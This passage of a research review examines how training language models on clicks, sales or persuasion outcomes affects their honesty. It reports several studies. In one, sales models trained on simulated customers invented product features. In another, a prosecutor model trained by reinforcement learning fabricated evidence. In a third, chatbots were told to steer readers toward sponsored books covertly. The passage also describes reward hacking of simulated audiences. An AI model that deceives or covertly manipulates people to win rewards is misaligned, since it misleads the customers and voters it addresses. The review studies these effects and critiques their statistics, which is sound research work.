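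All the correlations are small, so no simple rule about punctuation or length can explain 87% accuracy. Jung and An retrained one version without any pairs that contained a question mark, and it did just as well on the question headlines in the test. It must have learned about them indirectly, from other features of the text that are harder to identify. Banerjee and Urminsky point out that publishers test headlines one article at a time and seldom vary them in a way that would reveal general principles. Upworthy's editors changed many things at once, so a headline with a number in it may have won for another reason.

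In one pair, the winning headline, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree.", had a click-through rate of 1.20%. The loser, "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?", had 0.27%. The loser asks a question but names the superhero, which the winner withholds. Jung and An selected this pair because both untrained models got it wrong and the trained one got it right, so it isn't typical. None of the seven features they measured captures withheld information, so they cannot tell how much of the trained model's skill consists of recognizing it.

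### How a small advantage becomes clickbait

A model trained to write headlines that win clicks can learn to exaggerate, whereas predicting clicks is harmless by itself. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, researchers fine-tuned a model on 23,437 headlines from A/B tests, and the share of its headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. Its headlines also became more exaggerated overall and used a smaller vocabulary. In slides on the project, Sudhir, of Yale University, identifies the data as Upworthy's and calls the result reward hacking.

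A word does not need to be very effective for this to happen. The odds that a headline contained "shocking" rose by a factor of about 110. Under the standard training objective, a score lead of $\Delta r$ multiplies a text's relative probability by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is 0.1, a factor of 110 requires

$$\Delta r = 0.1 \times \ln 110 \approx 0.47$$

and by the Bradley-Terry formula, a text with that lead wins 62% of its comparisons. A word with a moderate advantage can thus end up in almost half of all headlines. Upworthy's tests measured how readers reacted to an occasional "shocking" headline, and there is no reason to expect the same reaction on a page full of them.

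*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) defines clickbait as ordinary ways of attracting interest taken too far, which fits this result. On that view, a developer cannot eliminate clickbait by banning a fixed list of words, because a word that is fine in one headline may be excessive when it appears in forty.

A/B testing can also make content more uniform without a language model. Ottaviani and colleagues simulated a social network whose members passed headlines on to one another, with and without a publisher running A/B tests. In preliminary results, the tests made the headlines more alike because features that succeeded early displaced the others. The simulated people had the same tastes, which probably exaggerates the effect.

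### Training against clickbait

*Clickbait?* (2019) used reinforcement learning to make headlines more sensational, with headlines that had received many comments as the examples to follow. Later work has mostly tried to keep text appealing without making it too sensational.

The method in *From What Works to Why It Works* gives the model explanations along with the results. A language model reads small batches of headline pairs and proposes reasons the winners won, such as a gap in what the reader knows or a focus on one person. The researchers keep the reasons that improve the generated headlines across the training data, search for the best combination, and include it as text during fine-tuning. The explanations are meant to influence how the model changes during fine-tuning, while the usual KL penalty limits how much it changes.

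Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines to those from ordinary fine-tuning by 38% to 31.5%. Clickbait and exaggeration decreased and the vocabulary recovered, although the method did not target any of these directly. Penalizing clickbait directly did not improve all the measures at once. The results are encouraging, but evaluators' preferences are not clicks, and Kamigaito and colleagues found that ads people rated more attractive tended to have a lower CTR. A live test is needed to show whether the more restrained headlines also get more clicks. One of the explanations, the gap in the reader's knowledge, is also the basis of much clickbait, so the method may reduce exaggeration more than it reduces the withholding of information.

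*LLM-guided headline rewriting* leaves the language model unchanged and steers it as it writes, with a technique called FUDGE. A small guide model estimates, for each possible next word, whether the finished headline will have a desired property:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{text so far, property}) \;\propto\; P(\text{word} \mid \text{text so far}) \times P(\text{property} \mid \text{text so far, word})$$

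Suppose the language model assigns "shocking" and "new" equal probability, and the guide gives the headline a 20% chance of avoiding clickbait after "shocking" and an 80% chance after "new". "New" then becomes four times as likely as "shocking". An editor can adjust how strongly the guides act without retraining the language model. But the guides learned from real neutral headlines and clickbait versions that a language model had made from them, so they recognize clickbait as a model writes it, which may not match what misleads or disappoints readers.

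### Clicks as evidence of what readers want

There is a reasonable case for trusting clicks, because readers make them without being asked for an opinion, and opinions about headlines are often wrong. Respondents to Ye and colleagues' survey could not tell which headlines were catchier, and the untrained Qwen model favored questions that readers skipped. Jung and An note that readers may dislike clickbait and still click on it, but they did not survey anyone, so their study does not show how much readers' stated tastes differ from their behavior.

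Not everything that people associate with clickbait increases clicks. Ottaviani and colleagues distinguish clickbait as a style, with emotional language and unusual punctuation, from clickbait as whatever gets the most clicks. In Jung and An's data, question marks reduced clicks, so an editor choosing headlines by clicks would have dropped them. Addressing the reader as "you" and adding emphasis made no measurable difference.

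This evidence is limited because a reader clicks before seeing the article, so the click reflects what the reader expected from the headline. If the Yoko Ono article had disappointed everyone who opened it, the archive would contain the same data. Clicks also don't show the reader's motive, which may be anger. *Emotion Sells*, by Shin, DeFelice and Kim, distinguishes "information bait" from "rage bait" in news headlines on social media, and finds that conservative outlets and outlets that began online were more likely to use rage bait.

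The Kuaishou result is some evidence that attracting people and holding their attention are different skills. A trained model using only text could predict headline clicks well but could barely predict which video a person would keep watching. The comparison is loose, because a caption is a small part of a video and the two audiences have little in common. A better experiment would assign headlines at random, as Upworthy did, and record how long people read or ask them whether the article was what they expected.

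Publishers already have some of this information. Ye and colleagues write that the news industry is focusing more on content quality and on whether readers come back, and that LOLA could optimize for time spent on an article instead of clicks. Kuaishou applied a similar idea when it excluded from its training data notifications that had led to too many very short views. Both measures would count against a headline that people regretted opening, though neither shows whether a reader came away better informed.

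## Models trained to win simulated customers

A developer who has no readers or shoppers to test on can use a language model to simulate them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained sales models this way at Stanford University, then checked whether the pitches stayed true to the products, which is rarely possible with click logs. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's essay on competitions that turn into a race to the bottom, according to a post on the linguistics blog Language Log (*Moloch's bargain*).

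### Two pitches and twenty customers

The sellers were Qwen3-8B, the model behind Baidu's ad writer, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model of the same size. El and Zou took 1,024 descriptions of electronics from Amazon for training and another 1,024 for testing. They asked the models for a one-paragraph pitch that would encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

For each training product, the model wrote two pitches, writing out some reasoning before each. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 customers based on film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each customer commented on the two pitches and had to buy one of the products. The choice depended only on the character and the pitches, so customers couldn't tell if a feature was invented.

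El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other. The model then learns from the winners by supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes

$$L_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(m_{\text{win}} \mid a)\big]$$

where $a$ is the product description, $m_{\text{win}}$ is the winning pitch with its reasoning, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives it. One version of Alibaba's title writer learned in much the same way.

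The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the customers wrote about the two pitches:

$$L_{\text{TFB}} = L_{\text{RFT}} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\Big]$$

Here $t_i$ is the comment from customer $i$, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two pitches. A vote only ranks whole texts, whereas a customer commenting on the bookstore's ad might praise the line about a weekend with a new book and object to a vague discount. The sum contains 20 comments for every winning pitch, so much of the model's training is on customer reactions. Either method takes one to two hours on a single graphics processor.

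### Pitches that won more often

After training, each model competed against its untrained version on the test products. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the pitches for misrepresentation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the sales results for both audiences. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

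| Seller | Win rate, film characters | Flagged pitches | Win rate, demographic profiles | Flagged pitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% | – | 1.17% |
| Qwen, winners only | 50.1% | 1.43% | 54.0% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, winners and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% | 57.8% | 1.24% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% | – | 2.44% |
| Llama, winners only | 56.3% | 2.41% | 58.8% | 2.70% |
| Llama, winners and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% | 57.1% | 3.58% |

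Training on comments helped little in sales. In head-to-head comparisons judged by the film characters, the comment-trained version beat the winners-only version 49.9% of the time for Qwen and 50.5% for Llama. The only clear benefit was for Qwen with the demographic audience, where the comment-trained version won 53.3% of the time.

One of the test products was a case for a Garmin Fenix 5X watch. The untrained model did not mention what the case was made of. The model trained on winners wrote "high-quality materials", and the one trained on both winners and comments wrote "soft and flexible silicone material". The product description had not mentioned silicone, so the model had no basis for the claim, though it may well have been true. A customer who wanted silicone might have bought the case for that reason.

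Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, but the numbers behind the percentages are small. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and their rates for the film-character audience correspond to these counts out of 1,024 pitches:

| Seller | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| Qwen, winners only | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen, winners and comments | 10 | 15 | 14 |
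| Llama, untrained | 18 | 26 | 26 |
| Llama, winners only | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| Llama, winners and comments | 28 | 26 | 26 |

Llama's median count is 26 with or without training. Nearly all of the reported increase comes from one run in which GPT-4o flagged only 18 of the untrained model's pitches. Qwen's increase is more consistent, about five pitches for the winners-only version, but two independent counts of this size would typically differ by about that much by chance.

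The untrained models learned from neither audience, so any difference in their misrepresentation rates between the two halves of the experiment should be noise. For the untrained Qwen, the rates were 0.91% and 1.17%, a gap half as large as the rise El and Zou attribute to training on winners. The sales results suggest that training made misrepresentation somewhat more common, but they don't establish by how much.

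Misrepresentation was not the main reason for the extra sales. If every flagged pitch from the comment-trained Llama had won its contest, instead of half of them, the win rate would have risen by 1.3 percentage points, because only 2.6% of its pitches were flagged. The actual gain was 5.9 points, so a seller could have discarded the flagged pitches and kept most of the benefit. In Microsoft's Bing experiment, by contrast, penalizing unsupported phrases removed about three quarters of the predicted gain in clicks.

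### What the detector could find

GPT-4o had to judge whether each pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct. That wording fits false advertising poorly, because a false ad normally deceives people without recommending deception to anyone. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgments by labeling 20 sales pitches by hand. Their labels matched GPT-4o's for 8 of the 10 positive cases and all 10 negative ones.

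That is reasonable accuracy, but on a very small sample. If 5% of the pitches that GPT-4o passed were misleading, a random ten of them would still include no misleading ones 60% of the time. The true rate of misrepresentation could therefore be several times the reported 1–4%, and the effect of training on the missed cases is unknown.

El and Zou applied the same training to campaign statements based on candidates' biographies and to social media posts based on news articles. For these tasks the detector counted any number missing from the source as disinformation, which catches invented statistics but misses false claims without numbers. In election statements, disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama, and populist language also became more common. On social media, Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 3.97% after training on winners and to 4.79% with comments,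 the clearest change in the study. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article had said at least 78. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 6.64% after training on winners and to 5.53% with comments, though chance may explain much of the fall, since the same untrained Llama scored 5.86% in the experiment with the demographic audience.

### The "6.3% increase in sales"

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama with the film characters, but they come from different training methods. Training on winners alone raised sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while training on comments as well raised them by 5.9% and 14.0%. This mismatch is minor, but for elections the abstract combines a gain in votes from Llama with increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen. The social media figures all come from one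 model and one method.

The two sales figures also measure change in different ways. The trained model's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above 50%, so its share of purchases grew by about 12.5% in relative terms, from 50% to 56.3%. The 14.0% is a relative increase in flagged pitches, from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, or about three more in 1,024. In percentage points, the two increases are 6.3 and 0.3.

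Total sales did not increase, because every customer had to buy one of the two products, so the trained seller gained customers only by taking them from the untrained one. If both sellers used the same training, each would return to about half the market, with slightly less accurate pitches. This outcome supports El and Zou's worry about a race to the bottom better than the abstract's figures do.

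These figures were in the paper's original abstract, and El and Zou kept them in the abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The blog Language Log reproduced them in October 2025, a few days after the paper appeared, and one reader objected to the "spurious precision" of figures such as 188.6% more disinformation. The run-by-run counts support the objection, at least for sales.

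*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported plain win rates for Qwen instead, such as 50.5% against 49.5% in sales. It said that using a few AI characters in place of a large human audience was a significant limitation. El and Zou do not appear to have replied directly to either criticism, but they tested some pitches on people.

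El and Zou recruited 40 people online, 38 of whom passed the attention checks. They showed participants pairs of pitches, one from an untrained model and one from a trained model, covering 49 sales scenarios. Participants said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and 520 of their 925 choices (56.2%) favored the trained model. El and Zou calculated a p-value of 0.00016 by treating every answer as independent. But 19 people judged each pair, and their answers probably resembled one another. If answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.02.

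The survey is fairly good evidence that pitches trained on simulated customers also appeal to real people, although it measured stated preference rather than purchases. It provides almost no evidence about deception, because at the rates in the table only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a flagged claim.

### Longer training and more invention

El and Zou's models learned from a single round of choices between two drafts, which limits how far training can push a rare habit. Let $p$ be the share of drafts with an invented feature and $w$ the chance that such a draft beats one without. The share among the winners is then

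$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,w \;\approx\; 2pw$$

If misleading pitches won every contest, a model that imitated the winners would produce them twice as often. Qwen's rise from 0.91% to 1.43% matches a win rate of about 79% for misleading pitches, and Llama's smaller rise matches one of about 53%. An increase well beyond doubling, as in Qwen's social media posts, would mean that the model had generalized from the winners instead of just copying them, unless the measured starting rate was too low by chance.

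Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B and a related 4-billion-parameter model on criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court, with 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing. The trained model played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played a juror. Each game had a fixed list of evidence, and any claim outside it counted as a fabrication. After three exchanges, the prosecutor was rewarded mainly for how much the juror's stated probability of conviction had increased.

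After 100 training steps, a juror who began at a 10% probability of conviction ended 86 points higher. Before training, the smaller model had moved such a juror by 49 points and the larger one by 37. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also invented substantially more claims than before in a task they had not trained on, in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house.

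In a separate analysis, Wei and colleagues compared the strategies used in 8,800 games, adjusting for the case and the instructions. Logical appeals were associated with larger changes in belief, as were misrepresentation and false information. The reward didn't depend on whether an argument was honest, so training could favor whichever kind was easier to produce.

Some of the fabrications were mistakes. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were accurate, and later versions accepted more of them as true. A seller who relies on the model to check its own ads would lose some of that protection as training continues. Teaching the model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a small amount of fine-tuning on honest examples and a penalty for misleading ones.

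Both studies used a language model as the audience. A real juror or shopper might not believe the same made-up claims, and training that exploits how easily a simulated customer is persuaded is a form of reward hacking, a problem Meta also had with AdLlama.

### When simulated customers can stand in for real ones

Three researchers at Spotify have worked out what a simulation needs to get right. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, show that simulated customers do not have to behave exactly like real ones. It is enough if their responses can be translated into real behavior through a calibration function:

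$$\mu(x, y^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X = x,\; Y^* = y^*\big]$$

Here $Y$ is what a real person does, $Y^*$ is the simulated response and $X$ is what the experimenter knows about the person. Suppose the bookstore's simulated customers rate ads out of 10, and in past tests real customers bought 2% of the time after seeing ads rated 6 and 3% after ads rated 8. If a new line raises the average rating from 6 to 8, the store should expect purchases to rise by one percentage point. Written generally, the effect of replacing version 0 with version 1 is

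$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(X,Y^*) \mid W=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(X,Y^*) \mid W=0\big]$$

where $W$ is the version shown. The calculation depends on two assumptions. Surrogacy requires the simulated response to capture everything about the wording that affects real buyers. For the bookstore, two ads with the same rating would have to sell equally well to similar people. Comparability requires the relationship between ratings and purchases to be the same in the past tests and in the new simulation.

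An invented claim can easily violate surrogacy. If the bookstore's ad falsely promises signed copies, the simulated customers may rate it 8 because they can't check. Some real customers will look at the product page, find no mention of a signature and leave. The ad then sells less than an honest ad with the same rating, and nothing in the simulation reveals the difference.

Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 Upworthy headline tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They simulated readers with GPT-4o mini, the same model that played El and Zou's customers, but had it predict a click-through rate instead of acting as a character. Among real readers, a question lowered the click-through rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model predicted a drop of 0.045 points, which was in the right direction but only 39% of the size. The two most flexible calibrations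 increased the predicted drop to 0.072 and 0.079 points. Persson and colleagues conclude that calibration closes the gap, because the remaining difference could be due to chance, but the calibrated estimates are only about two thirds of the human effect.

Averaging several answers helps with random variation in what the model says. Under a simple linear calibration, the share of the true effect that an experimenter recovers is

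$$R_K = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/K}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the model's average responses from one case to another, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its repeated answers to the same question, and $K$ is the number of answers averaged. If the two variances are equal, one answer recovers half of the effect and ten recover 91%. But averaging doesn't correct an error that all the answers share. El and Zou's 20 customers had different personalities, yet one model produced all of them, so they may all have been too ready to believe a specific detail like silicone.

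How well a simulation works also depends on what its model has learned. Persson and colleagues expect surrogacy to fail in most cases when a general-purpose model relies only on its broad knowledge of people, as GPT-4o mini did for El and Zou. Training on a company's usage logs should make the simulation more realistic, but the model may still not learn how people react to a change. The most promising option is to train the model on past experiments, including records of who saw which version, and then simulate similar changes.

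Training a sales model, however, rewards new wording that may be unlike anything in the past tests. Persson and colleagues note that a calibration can pass every check on old experiments and still fail on a new one, so they recommend a pilot with real people. The pilot should be larger when a wrong decision would have serious consequences or the new version is unusual. El and Zou's survey resembles such a pilot for ordinary pitches. A pilot for deception would need to show people many pairs of pitches, with a false claim in one pitch of each pair, and let them look up the product.

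### Returns, reputation and the law

The simulation ends when the customer chooses a product. A real customer can buy nothing, compare the pitch with reviews, or discover that the watch case is hard plastic and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrications, which could reduce the harm they found. A reward based on purchases minus returns would reflect some of that reaction, but one based on clicks would not.

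*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace in which AI merchants wrote their own product listings over several rounds, so a false listing could hurt a merchant's reputation later. The merchants saw only some of a product's true features, along with their rivals' listings. Under competitive pressure, they fabricated features in 63–80% of listings even when they were instructed to be honest. These rates are far higher than those El and Zou found, probably because the merchants had missing product details to fill in and could see competing listings.

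The marketplace could not check the products, so it relied on complaints. After each round, it lowered a merchant's reputation by

$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D-\tau)$$

where $D$ is the merchant's complaint rate, $r$ is its current reputation from 0 to 1, $c$ sets the overall severity, $\tau$ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives and $\lambda$ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers. With the values in the study, $\tau = 0.075$ and $\lambda = 3.6$, a complaint rate of 5% costs nothing, because even honest sellers get some mistaken complaints. A rate of 17.5% costs a top-rated seller $0.46c$ and a seller with no reputation $0.10c$. Trusted sellers pay more because buyers scrutinize them less and complain less often about each false claim.

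The merchants fabricated much less once it lost them sales, but only when Yang and colleagues also reminded them, after each fall in their score, to reconsider what might have caused it. Stating the reputation rule in advance did not produce the same self-correction. These models were following instructions rather than being trained on the results, so the study doesn't show whether a reward that included later sales would teach models to be honest without the reminder.

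Reputation also depends on buyers noticing that they have been misled. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. When AI agents played both sides over repeated rounds, widespread fraud by the sellers went unpunished because the buyers focused mostly on price. Without legal liability, one-time markets often broke down altogether. Giving the sellers some concern for others reduced dishonesty but did not fix their pricing.

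In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The commission generally considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It doesn't have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive, so a company can't excuse a false claim by saying that a model wrote it. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

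By this standard, it is risky for an ad to call a case "silicone" if the seller has not confirmed the material. El and Zou argue that the claim could be unlawful, and it is specific enough for a regulator to check. They place "high-quality materials" in a gray area, because vague praise can raise expectations without saying anything clearly false. A model trained under strict penalties for factual errors might therefore move toward vague praise, which sells but is hard for a regulator to check.

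The law can deter the company that runs the ad, but it changes what the model learns only if the developer builds a similar penalty into training, as Microsoft did at Bing. El and Zou's simulated customers imposed no such penalty, including on the seller of the silicone watch case.

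## Experiments that measure persuasion itself

El and Zou simulated their buyers, and an ad platform's click log contains little about the people who clicked. In other experiments, researchers show real people text written by a language model, randomly vary the model's goal, and measure what the people choose, believe or give away. None of these models learned from ad clicks, but the results are still useful for assessing click training because they show how much a language model can change what people think and do, and how much of that change would show up in a count of clicks.

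### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each pick one to keep from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. A program randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to treat as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, so without promotion people would have picked one about 20% of the time. Anything above 20% is the effect of the promotion, much as in a lift test.

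Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest asked a chatbot, which searched the catalog for them and ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The experiment had five versions:

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
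| Chat, placement | Showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Told the chatbot to steer people toward them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, disclosed persuasion | Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | Told the chatbot to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a person named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

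Putting sponsored books first made little difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book to about 41 points above chance, and the five models did not differ significantly. Hiding the intent halved that effect, but only 15% of people then reported any bias, compared with 22% when the intent was not hidden. This matters for ChatGPT, which began testing ads in 2026, because the risk depends much more on what the chatbot is told to do than on where a sponsored item appears.

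Disclosure lowered the rate by 5.7 points, but the change was not statistically significant. The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. Salvi and colleagues ran the disclosed and hidden versions about two weeks after the others, with newly recruited people, which makes this comparison slightly weaker than a single randomized test. The low detection score in the disclosed version is odd because the labels identified the sponsored books. Some people may have seen the labels without concluding that the chatbot's advice was biased.

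A more explicit warning might work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues where earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a label made little difference. The results of the book experiment are also consistent with a reduction of a few points, which that experiment was too small to detect reliably.

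Picking a book resembles a click, so to measure something closer to a purchase, Salvi and colleagues then offered each person a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Persuasion therefore shifted sales toward sponsored books without detectably increasing the total. If people kept sponsored books at the same rate as other books, about 35%, sponsored sales rose from about 8 per 100 shoppers with search to about 21 with the persuasive chatbot.

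Finally, the researchers told everyone which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion version and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search version. About one in seven of the persuaded readers who had kept a book gave it up after this disclosure. Most still kept their book, so the chatbot had usually found them one they were content with, or at least preferred to a dollar.

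### Praise, caveats and few outright lies

Salvi and colleagues classified how the chatbots described each book. In the undisguised version, the chatbot used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. It linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often and cited their popularity 33 points more often. It made demonstrably false claims about them only 3 points more often.

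The chatbot also attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics were the best predictors of whether a person chose a sponsored book, ahead of any kind of praise. However, the experiment did not randomly assign the tactics, so the chatbot may have been less positive about the other books because the reader already favored the sponsored one.

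An ad writer such as AdLlama could not learn this tactic from its data, because a bookstore writes its own ad but not the ads for rival stores' books beside it. A shopping assistant describes all the products a shopper is comparing. Training on ad clicks can therefore teach a model to praise a product, while training an assistant's recommendations on clicks could also teach it to neglect the alternatives.

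A filter for false claims would miss nearly all of this. When a book was sponsored, the chatbots were 43 percentage points more likely to make plausible claims about its reception that nobody could verify from the catalog. These claims resemble the phrase "high-quality materials" in El and Zou's watch-case pitch.

All five general-purpose models did this when given a few lines of instructions, without any training on the experiment's sales. In the version where the chatbot only showed sponsored books first, it described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same style. A company therefore does not need click records to build a persuasive sales assistant. The experiment cannot show where the models' ability to sell came from, or whether training on sales would have increased it.

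### Training on changed minds

The largest test of such training concerned politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in final ratings between participants the model tried to persuade and a control group.

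The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. First, they used supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. Second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Kuaishou had used a reward model trained on clicks in the same way.

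The table shows, in percentage points, the effect of both methods on open Llama models and the difference between two releases of GPT-4o.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

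The reward model raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn persuasion in the broad sense from records of audience responses, provided the records measure opinions. Comparing texts worked better than imitating the successful ones, as it did at Alibaba, where the model learned from clicks.

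Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that their replies were too similar for the reward model to have much choice. The arithmetic of choosing the best of $k$ drafts supports this:

$$\text{gain per reply} \approx \rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true persuasiveness, $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and that persuasiveness, and $m_k$ is how many standard deviations above the average the best of $k$ drafts from a bell curve typically lies (1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20). If all 12 drafts argue in nearly the same way, $\sigma$ is close to zero and even a perfect reward model can add almost nothing. Reinforcement learning might achieve more because it can move a model toward replies it would rarely have drafted, but this experiment did not include it.

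The GPT-4o comparison shows that ordinary development can affect persuasiveness more than deliberate persuasion training does. OpenAI changed the model between the two releases by methods outsiders could not observe, and the newer one was more persuasive and much less accurate. Nothing in the experiment indicates that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive.

### More claims and less accurate ones

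Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. The researchers tried eight strategies in the models' instructions, and telling the model to provide information worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

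The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation on the Llama models. If each claim added 0.3 points, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, and the reward model was mostly selecting better arguments or wording rather than more facts.

As the number of claims rose, a smaller share of them were accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Almost 30% of claims were inaccurate with the combination of model, training and instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive.

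The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. As with El and Zou's sales pitches, a developer could in principle penalize false claims and keep most of the persuasion. Microsoft's ad writer lost most of its predicted gain under such a penalty, perhaps because a word such as "free" can get a click alone, while a nine-minute argument has room for many true points.

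### Which stage of training helped

A smaller experiment seems to reverse the result for imitation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans short texts on ten political questions and measured their agreement before and after each text. The texts came from GPT-4, a neutral source, or one of three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with most of its refusals removed. The first version was trained on conspiracy websites, which also got it to write persuasive text. The second was the first version trained further to imitate arguments from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic, and the third was the second trained further on preference pairs built from the same data.

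| Source of the text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after imitating arguments as well | 0.178 |
| Llama after preference pairs as well | 0.185 |

Imitation raised the effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and the preference pairs added no measurable gain. The models' starting points explain much of the disagreement with the larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which began with models that could already hold an ordinary conversation. This Llama had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so imitating arguments may mainly have taught it to write a proper argument again.

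For comparison with click training, the important stage is the last one, because it alone used records of which text had moved readers further. The method was a variant of direct preference optimization with the loss

$$L = \Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

where $y_w$ is the more persuasive argument and $y_l$ the less persuasive one. If $\tau$ is 0.5, training aims to make the winner about 2.7 times as probable relative to the loser as it was before, and then stops pushing. This limits how strongly the model reacts to a pair whose label is wrong.

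The lack of a gain is weak evidence that such training fails. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −0.05 to +0.06 for the effect of the preference pairs, and the upper end is almost four fifths of the gain from imitation. The pairs also reused data that the model had already seen. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and they measured opinions only immediately after reading.

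GPT-4's failure to persuade people more than a neutral text did probably reflects that model or its instructions more than a general limit of language models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that seven newer commercial models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

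### Real money for a charity

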